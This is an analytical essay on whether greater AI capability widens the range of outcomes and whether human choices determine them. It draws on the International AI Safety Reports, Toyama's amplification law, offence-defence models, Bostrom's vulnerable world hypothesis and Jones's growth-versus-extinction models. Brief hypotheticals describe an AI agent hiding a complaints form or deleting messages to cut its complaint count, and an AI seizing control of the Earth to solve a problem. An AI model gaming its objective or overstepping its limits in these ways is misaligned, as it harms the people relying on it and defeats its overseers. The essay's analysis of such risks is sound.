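# Do AI Outcomes Depend on Human Choices? The Case That Greater Capability Raises Both Benefits and Harms

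## Three claims and what would test them

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming, making images and operating a computer. Its capability is the range of tasks it can do and how well it does them, regardless of what people use it for. Many researchers, officials and developers believe that greater capability makes both very good and very bad outcomes possible, and that human decisions determine which occur. This belief matters for policy because it implies that laws, company rules and product design can change the outcome. Some critics expect AI to go well, or badly, almost whatever people do, while others think competition leaves nobody free to choose.

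The best-known statement of the claim that AI outcomes depend on human choices comes from a series of reports that followed the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) concluded that "nothing about the future of general-purpose AI is inevitable". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first full edition, to which 96 experts contributed. That edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), included among its key findings: "AI does not happen to us: choices made by people determine its future." Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) were more careful in the second edition, writing that AI's trajectory "is not fixed" and that the choices of developers, governments, institutions and communities will shape it. "Shape" is weaker than "determine", and they wrote in the same conclusion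 that AI's effects also depend on unpredictable technical breakthroughs and shifting economic conditions.

The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), subtitled "A matter of choice", says that development depends "less on what AI can do" than on people's imagination in reshaping economies and societies. Global Issues' *'Alarming' slowdown in human development* (2025) quotes Pedro Conceição, who directs the UNDP office responsible for the report: "The choices we make in the coming years will define the legacy" of the transition. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, held a conference based on the same idea on 28 October 2026. Its programme, *Confronting Our AI Future* (2026), calls the fears of workers, students and parents "valid, but they are not inevitable", and says the conference aims to move the discussion "from passive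 adaptation to active authorship". The institute headlined its November account of the day *AI's Future Is Still a Choice*.

These are statements of belief by well-informed people, and the passages contain no test of the claim. The Safety Reports are a good source only on the harms. Bengio left the benefits of AI, though "vast", outside the scope of the 2025 edition, along with how different approaches to regulation might affect the speed of development.

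### How developers make and release a model

Companies make many of what people call "choices about AI" while building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Developers first collect text, images and other data from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material, which can include dangerous technical knowledge. They then pre-train a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units whose connections have strengths called weights. In a language model, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Over billions or trillions of examples, the network learns grammar, facts and patterns of argument. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading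 system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

In post-training, the later stage, developers shape how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on selected examples, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others. The reward may come from people who judge which answer is better, or from an automatic check on whether a program runs or a calculation is correct. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Much of the progress of 2025 came from this technique. Developers can also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

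To deploy a model, a company joins it to other software and gives people access. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a browser and a memory, that let it pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The company may add guardrails, which are instructions, training or filters meant to stop a model from doing harm. It also decides whether to give the model to its own staff, to customers through a controlled interface, or to anybody who wants to download the weights. With a controlled interface, the company can watch for misuse and change the product after release. Once weights are released, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the guardrails more easily.

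AI capabilities have advanced quickly even since the last Safety Report. That report, by Bengio and colleagues, used evidence from before December 2025 and found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Most experts then agreed that AI could not solve mathematical problems that need novel insight. As of December 2026, the strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and mathematicians working with AI have settled problems that had been open for decades. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, which also have stronger unreleased models. More than a billion people use AI. Models still make things up, and use in most workplaces lags far behind what the systems can do. At the Stanford HAI conference, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson said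 he had never seen "such a gap between the capabilities and what's actually on the ground".

### Separating the claims

The common view bundles three claims together, and a little notation helps to pull them apart. Let k be the level of capability and let a stand for everything people choose about AI at that level: training, guardrails, access, laws, how firms and schools use it. Let V(k, a) be the value of the outcome. The range at capability k is then

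R(k) = V(k, best a) − V(k, worst a).

The amplification claim is that the range R(k) grows as k grows. Bengio and colleagues give the usual reason, that "the same capabilities that make these systems useful also create new risks". For example, a system that writes working code can also help to write malware. The range could also widen while every outcome improved, if the best outcomes improved fastest. But people who warn about AI normally mean that the top of the range rises and the bottom falls, which is a stronger claim.

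The dependence claim is that R(k) is large at a given k. It could be true even if developers stopped improving their models tomorrow, since today's systems might still be very beneficial under one set of laws and habits and very harmful under another.

The steering claim is that some person, company, state or group of states can in fact choose *a* and enforce that choice. It also limits the dependence claim, because the size of the range depends on which choices count. If we count every imaginable choice, such as all countries closing their data centres next week, the range is huge but not very informative. The dependence claim becomes interesting when *a* covers only options that somebody could really take.

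The table below illustrates the argument with invented numbers. Positive values are good and negative values are bad. The average treats the three choices as equally likely.

| Capability | Careful choice | Middling choice | Careless choice | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Medium | 20 | 10 | −6 | 8 | 26 |
| High | 100 | 30 | −40 | 30 | 140 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the average outcome improves tenfold, while the worst case falls from 0 to −40. An optimist who looks at averages and a pessimist who looks at worst cases can both read the table correctly and still disagree about whether the change is good.

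The averages weight the three choices equally. If the careless choice instead has probability p and the other two split the rest evenly, the expected value is 15 − 21p at medium capability and 65 − 105p at high capability. High capability is better than medium when p is below 50/84, or about 60%, and worse when p is above it. In these terms, steering is the power to change p. A body that could guarantee the careful choice would add 3 to the average at low capability, 12 at medium and 70 at high, so the ability to choose becomes more valuable as the range of outcomes widens.

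The notation simplifies in two ways. First, it treats k as given, but people also decide how fast capability grows. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the leading companies to pace frontier AI development, and *It's Déjà Vu All Over Again* (Froman, 2026) describes politicians and chief executives around the world rushing to respond. Amodei's proposal concerns k at least as much as a. Second, V is a single number, as if everybody shared one outcome, but a policy that raises V may still leave many people worse off.

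### Four positions

Some people think AI is good by default, meaning that greater capability improves outcomes under nearly any choice, even a careless one. In *The death of humanity*, a blunt example from the business press, Messer (2026) tells readers that the death in the title "is not coming" and that "the most magical age in human history" is on its way.

Others think the outcome is bad by default, meaning that beyond some level of capability, nearly every choice except not building the systems ends badly. The usual reason is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio found in 2025 that experts disagreed widely about this risk. Some thought it implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and some gave it a modest probability but took it seriously because it would be so severe.

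Technological determinists hold that technology follows its own fixed path and largely determines how society turns out, because if one inventor or country holds back, another soon takes the same step. Determinists can be optimistic or pessimistic about where that path leads.

The last position is that the outcome depends on human choices. In *AI Is a Choice*, Imas, El-Erian and Manyika (2026) call the path to collective good "narrow but feasible". They use game theory to argue that more cooperation could make AI work for everyone, provided workers, communities, AI companies and infrastructure builders all get a share of the gains.

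Many people fit none of these neatly, because they accept one claim and reject another. *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) presents the view of Juan Grigera, who studies technological change and development at King's College London. Grigera credits the UNDP with rejecting forecasts that infer social outcomes directly from what a machine can do, which amounts to accepting that outcomes depend on human choices. But Grigera objects to the word "we", because a worker dismissed by an algorithm, or a civilian in a war zone where AI picks the targets, has no part in the shared decision that the UNDP describes.

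People who believe AI can be steered disagree about who should steer it. Amodei appeals to the companies. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, prefers a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments. No such body exists with that power, so this is a claim about what people could build.

Steering might also be true now and false later. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026) discusses "We Must Act Now", a statement organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and signed by more than 200 people in July 2026. Görgen urges a decision on governance while it "is still ours". Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, fears that key decisions across society could soon pass from humans to machines. If that happened, outcomes might depend on choices as much as ever,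 but people would no longer be making them.

### What evidence can reach the claims

All three claims are about what would have happened had somebody chosen differently. At any one time the world has one level of capability and one set of choices, so we can observe only one outcome at each level the world reaches. Testing dependence requires outcomes from two different sets of choices at the same level of capability. Testing amplification is harder because it requires the best and worst outcomes at two or more levels. Even knowing all these outcomes wouldn't settle steering, which is about whether an attempt to move from one set of choices to another would succeed.

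Controlled experiments come closest to filling two cells in a row. A researcher gives the same model to two randomly chosen groups, varies only the guardrails or the instructions for use, and compares the results. If the results barely differ, that choice matters little. But such experiments are small and short, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the world.

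The claim is about whole societies, so comparing societies tests it better than smaller studies do. One way to compare them is a natural experiment, a real event, such as a ban in only one country, that lets researchers compare outcomes with and without it. But countries rarely choose their policies at random. A country with strong courts and unions may regulate AI more carefully, but it may also have fared better without that regulation.

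The obvious way to test the amplification claim is to track benefits and harms as models improve. A rising count of AI-assisted crimes is not enough to confirm it, because the number of users has also risen and some of those criminals would have managed without AI. Researchers therefore try to estimate marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk a model adds beyond that posed by existing models and other technologies. The stronger form of the claim would be less plausible if worst cases became milder as models improved, for instance because defenders gained more from AI than attackers did. The evidence is patchy. Bengio and colleagues describe it as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity, but say that researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities.

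Testing the claim about steering requires records of what companies and governments do. When a company promises to hold back a dangerous model, or a government passes a law, the test is whether this changes what anyone does, and whether the change lasts when a rival doesn't follow. Older technologies that states tried to restrict offer further cases, though AI may differ from them in ways that matter. Formal models can show which assumptions a conclusion needs, such as how much a firm loses by being careful when its competitors are not, but they don't supply observations.

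None of these methods can directly test claims about the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, which nobody could run as an experiment or study afterwards. Evidence about these outcomes has to come from models, small-scale experiments and smaller disasters, and people disagree about how far to extrapolate from it.

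## Arguments that capability raises benefits and harms together

The usual argument for the amplification claim has four steps:

1. Much of an AI system's capability consists of general skills, such as programming, planning, research and persuasion.
2. A general skill helps with many different goals.
3. People's goals differ, and some people want things that hurt others.
4. When a skill improves, the goals that depend on it become easier to reach, whether they are good or bad.

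A system that gets better at planning becomes more useful both to a charity organising food deliveries and to a gang organising robberies, even if the developer had only the charity in mind.

Few goals depend on skill alone, which weakens the fourth step. The charity also needs trucks, and the gang needs a way past the guards, so better planning may change little for either. Developers can also train a model to help the charity and refuse the gang, so a model need not serve every goal its skills could serve. But developers choose whether to train a model this way, and that choice matters more as the model's skills improve.

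### Toyama's law of amplification

Kentaro Toyama, a co-founder of Microsoft Research India, reached a similar conclusion by studying technology projects in poor countries. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (Toyama, 2011), he argued that information technology has a "multiplicative, and not additive" effect on what people and institutions already intend and are able to do. He has since called this the law of amplification.

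Some invented scores show why it matters whether a technology adds to outcomes or multiplies them. Suppose a well-run school does 4 units of good, a struggling school does 1, and a fraud ring does 2 units of harm, scored as −2. If a new technology added 3 to each score, they would become 7, 4 and 1, and the gap between best and worst would stay at 6. If it multiplied each by 3, they would become 12, 3 and −6, and the gap would grow to 18.

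Toyama's main field case is the telecentre, a kind of internet café that governments, charities and companies set up in poor, mostly rural communities to speed up development. Supporters hoped telecentres would bring schooling, medical advice and government services to villages. One paper suggested they could double rural incomes, and campaigners called for one in each of India's 640,000 villages. Some did help. At one in south India, a farmer spoke by video to a university expert and saved an okra crop and more than a hundred dollars. But a typical rural telecentre cost over $100 a month to run, most couldn't raise that much, and many closed within months or years. Nearly all the successful ones had a devoted non-profit or a talented entrepreneur behind them.

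Toyama attributes the failures to differences in access, capacity and motivation. Organisers in India often put telecentres in the busy, upper-caste part of a village, which kept lower-caste villagers away. The customers were often educated young men, because few others could use a computer and cope with an internet dominated by European languages. Most people who came wanted games, films or retouched family photographs more than lessons or health advice. In an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Toyama put the success or failure of the projects he had investigated down to the organisations in charge.

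The telecentres are better evidence about benefits than about harms. They show that a technology can do little good where people lack the means or the wish to use it well, but most of the failed centres closed without doing great damage. Toyama also describes the research on telecentres as limited in rigour and scale. For harms, he relies on shorter examples, such as households in Uganda that put phone credit ahead of food and clean water.

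He has since applied the law to AI. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Toyama: AI amplifies the good and the bad in society* (2023), he notes that ChatGPT helps honest writers brainstorm and bad students cheat, and that face recognition helps responsible police forces catch suspects and leads sloppy officials to arrest innocent people. He proposes changing the "underlying human forces" through law, culture and social norms. In the abstract of a talk for ICTforAg (2023), a conference on technology in farming, he predicts that AI will make well-resourced farms more efficient but do little directly for poor smallholders, whose main obstacles are financial and physical.

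Toyama's law is mostly about gaps between people at one time, while the amplification claim is about gaps between possible futures for the same society. The law supports the amplification claim only if the human forces can change, and Toyama's remedy assumes that people can change them. If a country's institutions were fixed, better technology would multiply whatever they already did, and each level of capability would have only one possible outcome.

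One part of the law may also not hold for AI. Toyama held that technology can't substitute for missing human capacity, but AI systems increasingly supply that capacity themselves. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, argues, "Every prior technology has complemented cognition. This one emulates it." If so, AI may help unskilled people most. That could narrow the gap between weak and strong schools but still widen the range of outcomes for society, because unskilled people with harmful aims would also become more capable. The essay's main example is biology, where AI could let people with less training design and make dangerous pathogens.

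### Harm without bad intent

A capable AI system can also do damage when everyone involved means well. The instructions people give it rarely cover everything they care about. A strong system carries out those instructions more effectively than a weak one, sometimes in ways its makers would have forbidden had they thought of them.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to reduce the number of customer complaints. A weak agent writes clumsy apologies, and the number hardly changes. A more capable agent might find a way to hide the complaints form or delete messages before anyone counts them. Both agents have the same instruction, but the more capable one does more damage because it is better at what it was literally told to do. *AI is not normal technology* gives a much more extreme hypothetical example, in which an AI seizes control of the Earth because it judges this to be the best way to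 solve a mathematical problem.

Greater capability could also reduce this kind of harm, since a better system may understand more of what people meant. The damage is roughly the distance between the system's goal and the intended one, multiplied by the system's power to act. If an improvement halves the distance and triples the power, damage rises by half. If it triples the power but cuts the distance to a quarter, damage falls by a quarter. A system can also understand what people want without pursuing it, so better understanding alone doesn't determine whether damage rises or falls.

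### When attackers and defenders both improve

These arguments don't imply that benefits and harms grow at the same rate. Security is a useful test because attackers and defenders often use the same tools. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, changes when both sides invest more. It finds that in some conflicts, extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

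Their simplest model concerns software flaws. A system contains N flaws. The attacker and the defender search independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none remain. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero day. If A is the attacker's effort and D the defender's, the expected number of zero days is

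min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender missed. The table applies the formula to a system with ten flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better search tools as equivalent to extra effort, so each row can stand for a level of AI capability. The second column gives their result when the attacker and defender put in equal effort, and the third applies the same formula to a defender who never looks for flaws.

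| Flaws each side's tools can find | Zero days if the defender searches equally hard | Zero days if the defender doesn't search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 7 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

When both sides search equally hard, the attacker does best at five units of effort. Below that level the two sides usually find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to exploit. Above it, the defender has found so many flaws that the attacker has few left to exploit, and at ten units the defender has found them all.

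In the last column, the difference between a diligent defender and an idle one grows in every row, even where the diligent defender is getting safer. For the amplification claim, this means the range of outcomes can widen even as the harm under the best choice falls.

The model leaves out important features of real software by assuming that programmers add no new flaws during the contest and that a defender who finds a flaw has dealt with it. If programmers write flawed code faster than defenders can search it, attackers may never run out of options. But automated tools may tend to find the same flaws for both sides, which would help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

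Garfinkel and Dafoe also set out general conditions that are enough to produce the pattern. Fully defending any one point must stop an attack there, and defenders with enough resources must be able to fully defend every point. At lower levels of investment, attackers must be able to find weakly defended points. Finally, the overall attack must fail if it fails at every point, and achieve something if it succeeds at any. They find a similar pattern in ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line but a large one can fill the whole front.

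Missile defence probably doesn't fit this pattern, because interceptors fired in large numbers interfere with one another. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its target. On average, five of ten missiles get through, and fifty of a hundred. So when both sides invest more, more missiles hit the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens and phishing for later work, so we can infer little about biological attacks or fraud from their result for software.

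### One technology may be enough

In the software model, the damage is the sum of many small losses, but some technologies might be so destructive that one or a few failures would outweigh everything else. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

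Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

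Bostrom's central example is "easy nukes". Making a real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Suppose one person in ten million would use such a bomb on a city. If only ten thousand people can build it, the chance that any of them would use it this way is about 0.1%. If a billion people can, the expected number of attackers is 100. The two cases differ only in how many people have access to the weapon, not in human nature.

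Bostrom describes other ways to reach devastation that don't require murderous individuals. Rival powers might have so much to gain from striking first that fear pushes one of them to do it. Millions of people might each do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as greenhouse gas emissions would if the climate were far more sensitive. A technology might also have a danger that nobody notices. Bostrom cites the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 because scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction.

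On this view, benefits could keep growing right up to the disaster, so past gains offer little reassurance. Bostrom says the hypothesis doesn't mean civilisation is doomed, because better policing and global governance could prevent the catastrophe. The outcome therefore depends on human choices, but very demanding ones. For technologies like easy nukes, he thinks general protection would require real-time surveillance of everybody in the world.

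Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage by any of the usual means, from guns and germs to hacking. He also warned against making policy around very unlikely extreme cases. His objection counts against the idea that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable, but less against a sudden discovery, since a single catastrophic invention could arrive without any earlier trend. That possibility also makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a long run of safe inventions could mean either that no such invention is possible or that we have been lucky so far.

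### Mistakes that better systems stop making

Some harms come from incompetence, and greater capability should reduce them. A model that knows more medicine gives fewer dangerous answers, and a more accurate face recognition system produces fewer false matches. In Toyama's example of the sloppy officials, better software would spare some innocent people from arrest even if the officials stayed sloppy. This is the best argument against assuming that every kind of harm must grow with capability.

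Total harm also depends on how much people use the system. Suppose a tool errs in 10% of cases and people use it 1,000 times, so it makes 100 mistakes. A better version errs in only 1% of cases, so people trust it with 50,000 cases and it makes 500 mistakes. Mistakes have increased fivefold even though the error rate fell, while correct answers have risen from 900 to 49,500. If people also give the better tool more serious work, each mistake may do more harm. If people had limited their use to 1,000 cases, the same improvement would have reduced the total harm.

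Reliability also helps with both beneficial and harmful tasks. A model that makes fewer programming errors is more useful to a hospital, but also to someone writing malware, whose attack might otherwise have failed. Greater accuracy therefore reduces harm from mistakes and increases harm from misuse, and which effect is larger will differ between fields.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that AI will have profound effects but expect them to come slowly. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025 and restated it in a guide to it that September. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that deployment takes much longer than invention. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws often have to change. Any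 of these steps can take years. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs of failing to modernise. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says he expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a sudden jump in capability won't cause an equally sudden jump in benefits or harms. People will have time and many chances to respond. The two researchers reject technological determinism for this reason and recommend concentrating on deployment. They also expect the argument to hold even if AI systems learn to improve themselves, because the main obstacles lie outside the systems.

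The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, found much of the economic evidence consistent with their view. In May 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But Thompson also set out the opposing view. Cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses," he wrote, whereas AI that builds better AI could develop dangerous abilities faster than laws or governments can cope with.

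Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Their economic argument rests on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse rests on the offence-defence balance and on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They noted that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption delays harms from ordinary use, such as job losses or bad decisions by a company's software, along with the benefits. But a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may take years to adopt the same model for its own defence. In the short run, slow adoption may therefore hold back the benefits more than the harms.

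Kapoor and Narayanan still think resilience can keep the harms down. They point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that defenders made good use of these tools even though anyone could download them. A biological attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and apply practical know-how that is hard to learn from text, and governments can put obstacles at each stage. But they admit that early internet attacks did serious damage before defences improved, that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly protected, and that the US government has done little to build resilience. Their relatively calm view of AI therefore depends on work that governments have mostly not yet done.

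*AI is not normal technology* objects that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted", and is no guide to what the world will look like in fifty years. That is a fair criticism of anyone who infers that an effect will be small because it is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor don't infer this, since they compare AI to electricity, but they decline to forecast beyond the period of slow adoption.

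The two sides disagree more directly about control. Narayanan and Kapoor say that keeping AI under control doesn't seem particularly hard, and that businesses will have little use for poorly controlled systems because such systems make too many errors. *AI is not normal technology* replies that companies racing one another have reasons to release flawed systems anyway, and that a single failure could be enough. The business argument works best for errors that customers notice and suffer from themselves, and is weaker for a rare failure that mostly harms other people.

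### Which versions of the claim survive

The amplification claim doesn't require benefits and harms to grow equally, and none of these arguments gives a reason to think they do. Attackers can gain before defenders, criminals can adopt a model before hospitals do, and a destructive invention might have no benefit of similar size.

The stronger claim, that the best outcomes improve while the worst get worse, is plausible for technologies that give many people great destructive power and for systems that pursue the wrong goal with increasing skill. It is more doubtful where most harm comes from simple mistakes.

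The claim that capability widens the range of outcomes is easier to defend, because it can hold even if harm falls when people choose well, so long as bad choices leave people much worse off by comparison. But it could be false in some cases. Suppose a better diagnostic system raises the value of care from 30 to 40 at the best clinics and from −20 to 5 at the worst, because even careless staff now get the right answer. Both improve, but the gap between them shrinks from 50 to 35. The range would narrow for AI as a whole if most improvements worked like this one and required little care or skill from users.

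## Models that weigh growth against catastrophe

If more capable AI makes both very good and very bad outcomes easier to reach, anyone deciding whether to use it has to weigh one against the other. Economists have built models that compare, on one scale, faster growth and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most of these models include a planner, a single decision-maker who acts for everyone and can run or stop the technology at will. They therefore assume that the use of AI can be controlled, and economists use them to study how much depends on the planner's choice.

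### When to stop using a dangerous technology

The Stanford economist Charles Jones wrote the simplest such model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes each person's consumption grow at a rate g per year but also carries a probability δ per year of killing everyone. American Economic Review: Insights published Jones's paper in 2024. The planner chooses T, the number of years to run the AI. If humanity survives, everyone consumes

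c = c₀ × e^(gT)

from then on, where c₀ is consumption today. The probability of survival is e^(−δT). The planner wants to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c),

where u(c) is the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from a year of life at consumption c. Being dead counts as zero.

Suppose the planner considers running the AI a little longer. Per year, the expected loss is δ × u(c), the chance of extinction times the wellbeing that extinction would destroy. The gain is g × c × u′(c), where g × c is the extra consumption and u′(c) is the wellbeing that one more unit of consumption brings. The planner should stop when loss and gain are equal:

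δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c).

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule

v(c\*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

The star marks the level of consumption at which the planner stops. v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption is $40,000, so v is about 6 today. v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra goods matter less to them.

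Jones sets g at 10%, five times the usual American growth rate. If δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of c/c₀. The logarithm must reach 4, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At 10% a year, the 55-fold increase takes 40 years. The probability of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three risk of extinction.

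If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on. The dividing line is δ = 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year.

The answer also changes if the value of extra consumption falls faster with wealth than log utility implies. The risk aversion parameter, γ, measures how fast it falls and equals 1 for log utility. With γ = 2, and today's consumption counted as 1, Jones's formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c, and v(c) = 7c − 1. Setting v to 10 gives c = 11/7, a rise of 57%. The planner reaches this level in 4.5 years and accepts a 4% risk. Utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify only a small risk.

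The table repeats Jones's results and applies the same formulas to a yearly risk of 0.5%.

| Yearly risk δ | g/δ | Log utility: years of use | Log utility: total risk | γ = 2: years of use | γ = 2: total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 20 | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |

Making the technology safer raises the total risk in both cases, because the planner responds by using it for longer. The log-utility planner at 0.5% is pursuing a million-fold increase in consumption, which is a reason to doubt log utility at such extremes. Jones also finds it "unappealing" that a planner with log utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction if AI could deliver infinite consumption.

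Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find the same sensitivity in a model where the danger builds gradually as consumption grows. When risk aversion is above 1, their planner tolerates very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth. When risk aversion is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and the amount depends more on how fast AI makes the economy grow.

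The comparison between 1% and 2% matters most for the claim that outcomes depend on human choices. If safety work can cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, the right decision under log utility changes from never using the AI to using it for 40 years. But the planner's expected wellbeing rises by only about 12%. A year of life scores 6 today and 10 after the boom. Refusing the AI therefore scores 6, while running it for 40 years at a 1% yearly risk gives a 67% chance of survival and an expected score of 0.67 × 10, or 6.7.

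Safety work is worth much more when nobody can be relied on to stop. Suppose the yearly risk is 2%, but the planner believes it is 1% and runs the AI for 40 years. The probability of survival falls to 45% and the score to 4.5, well below the 6 available from doing nothing. Halving the risk raises the score to 6.7 for a society that will run the AI for 40 years whatever the danger. In the model, choices can therefore matter in two ways, by lowering the risk and by ensuring that people know the risk well enough to stop in time.

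Jones calls the values of 1% and 2% "completely made up" and says that our uncertainty surely includes both. The model can't show which side of the dividing line the world is on.

Basing the single planner's choice on an average American also hides disagreement among the people affected. With γ = 2 and growth of 10%, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept only about 0.8%. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble for higher living standards.

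### Why longer lives change the answer

AI that speeds up medical research might also help people live longer. Jones examines this in a second model, in which the planner decides once whether to adopt the AI. Adopting it brings an immediate, one-time risk of extinction but raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year. Jones asks how large the risk can be before the planner should refuse.

With γ = 2 and no medical benefit, the limit is 4.9%. If AI brought infinite consumption at once, the limit would rise only to 7.1%. But if AI brought 10% growth and also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit would rise to 29%.

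The reason is that longer lives and extinction are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units". A second car adds less to wellbeing than the first, but an extra year of healthy life is worth about as much as the year before it. Most of the jump follows from arithmetic. Jones's planner discounts future wellbeing by 1% a year, in addition to a person's 1% annual chance of dying. Cutting the death rate to 0.5% lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a life worth a third more. The planner would accept a 25% risk of extinction for that gain alone.

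Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the risk a planner accepts. If AI brings only wealth, a planner who puts more weight on the future accepts less risk because there is more to lose. But if AI also lengthens lives, every future generation benefits, so the planner may accept more. In one of Jones's examples with infinite consumption and very little discounting, the planner with γ = 2 accepts a risk of up to 3% if AI doesn't lengthen lives and up to 91% if it does.

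Few people would accept a 91% risk of extinction, partly because many see extinction as worse than the model does. Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and including that view would lower the limits on acceptable risk. The example also assumes that the medical gains come only with the danger. If researchers could get them from narrower, safer AI systems, or a few years later from better-tested ones, there would be much less reason to accept such a large risk.

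### How much to spend on safety

The first paper leaves out spending on safety, although Jones points out that it might be worthwhile to delay AI until safety work had lowered the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) examines that spending and assumes that AI development will go ahead.

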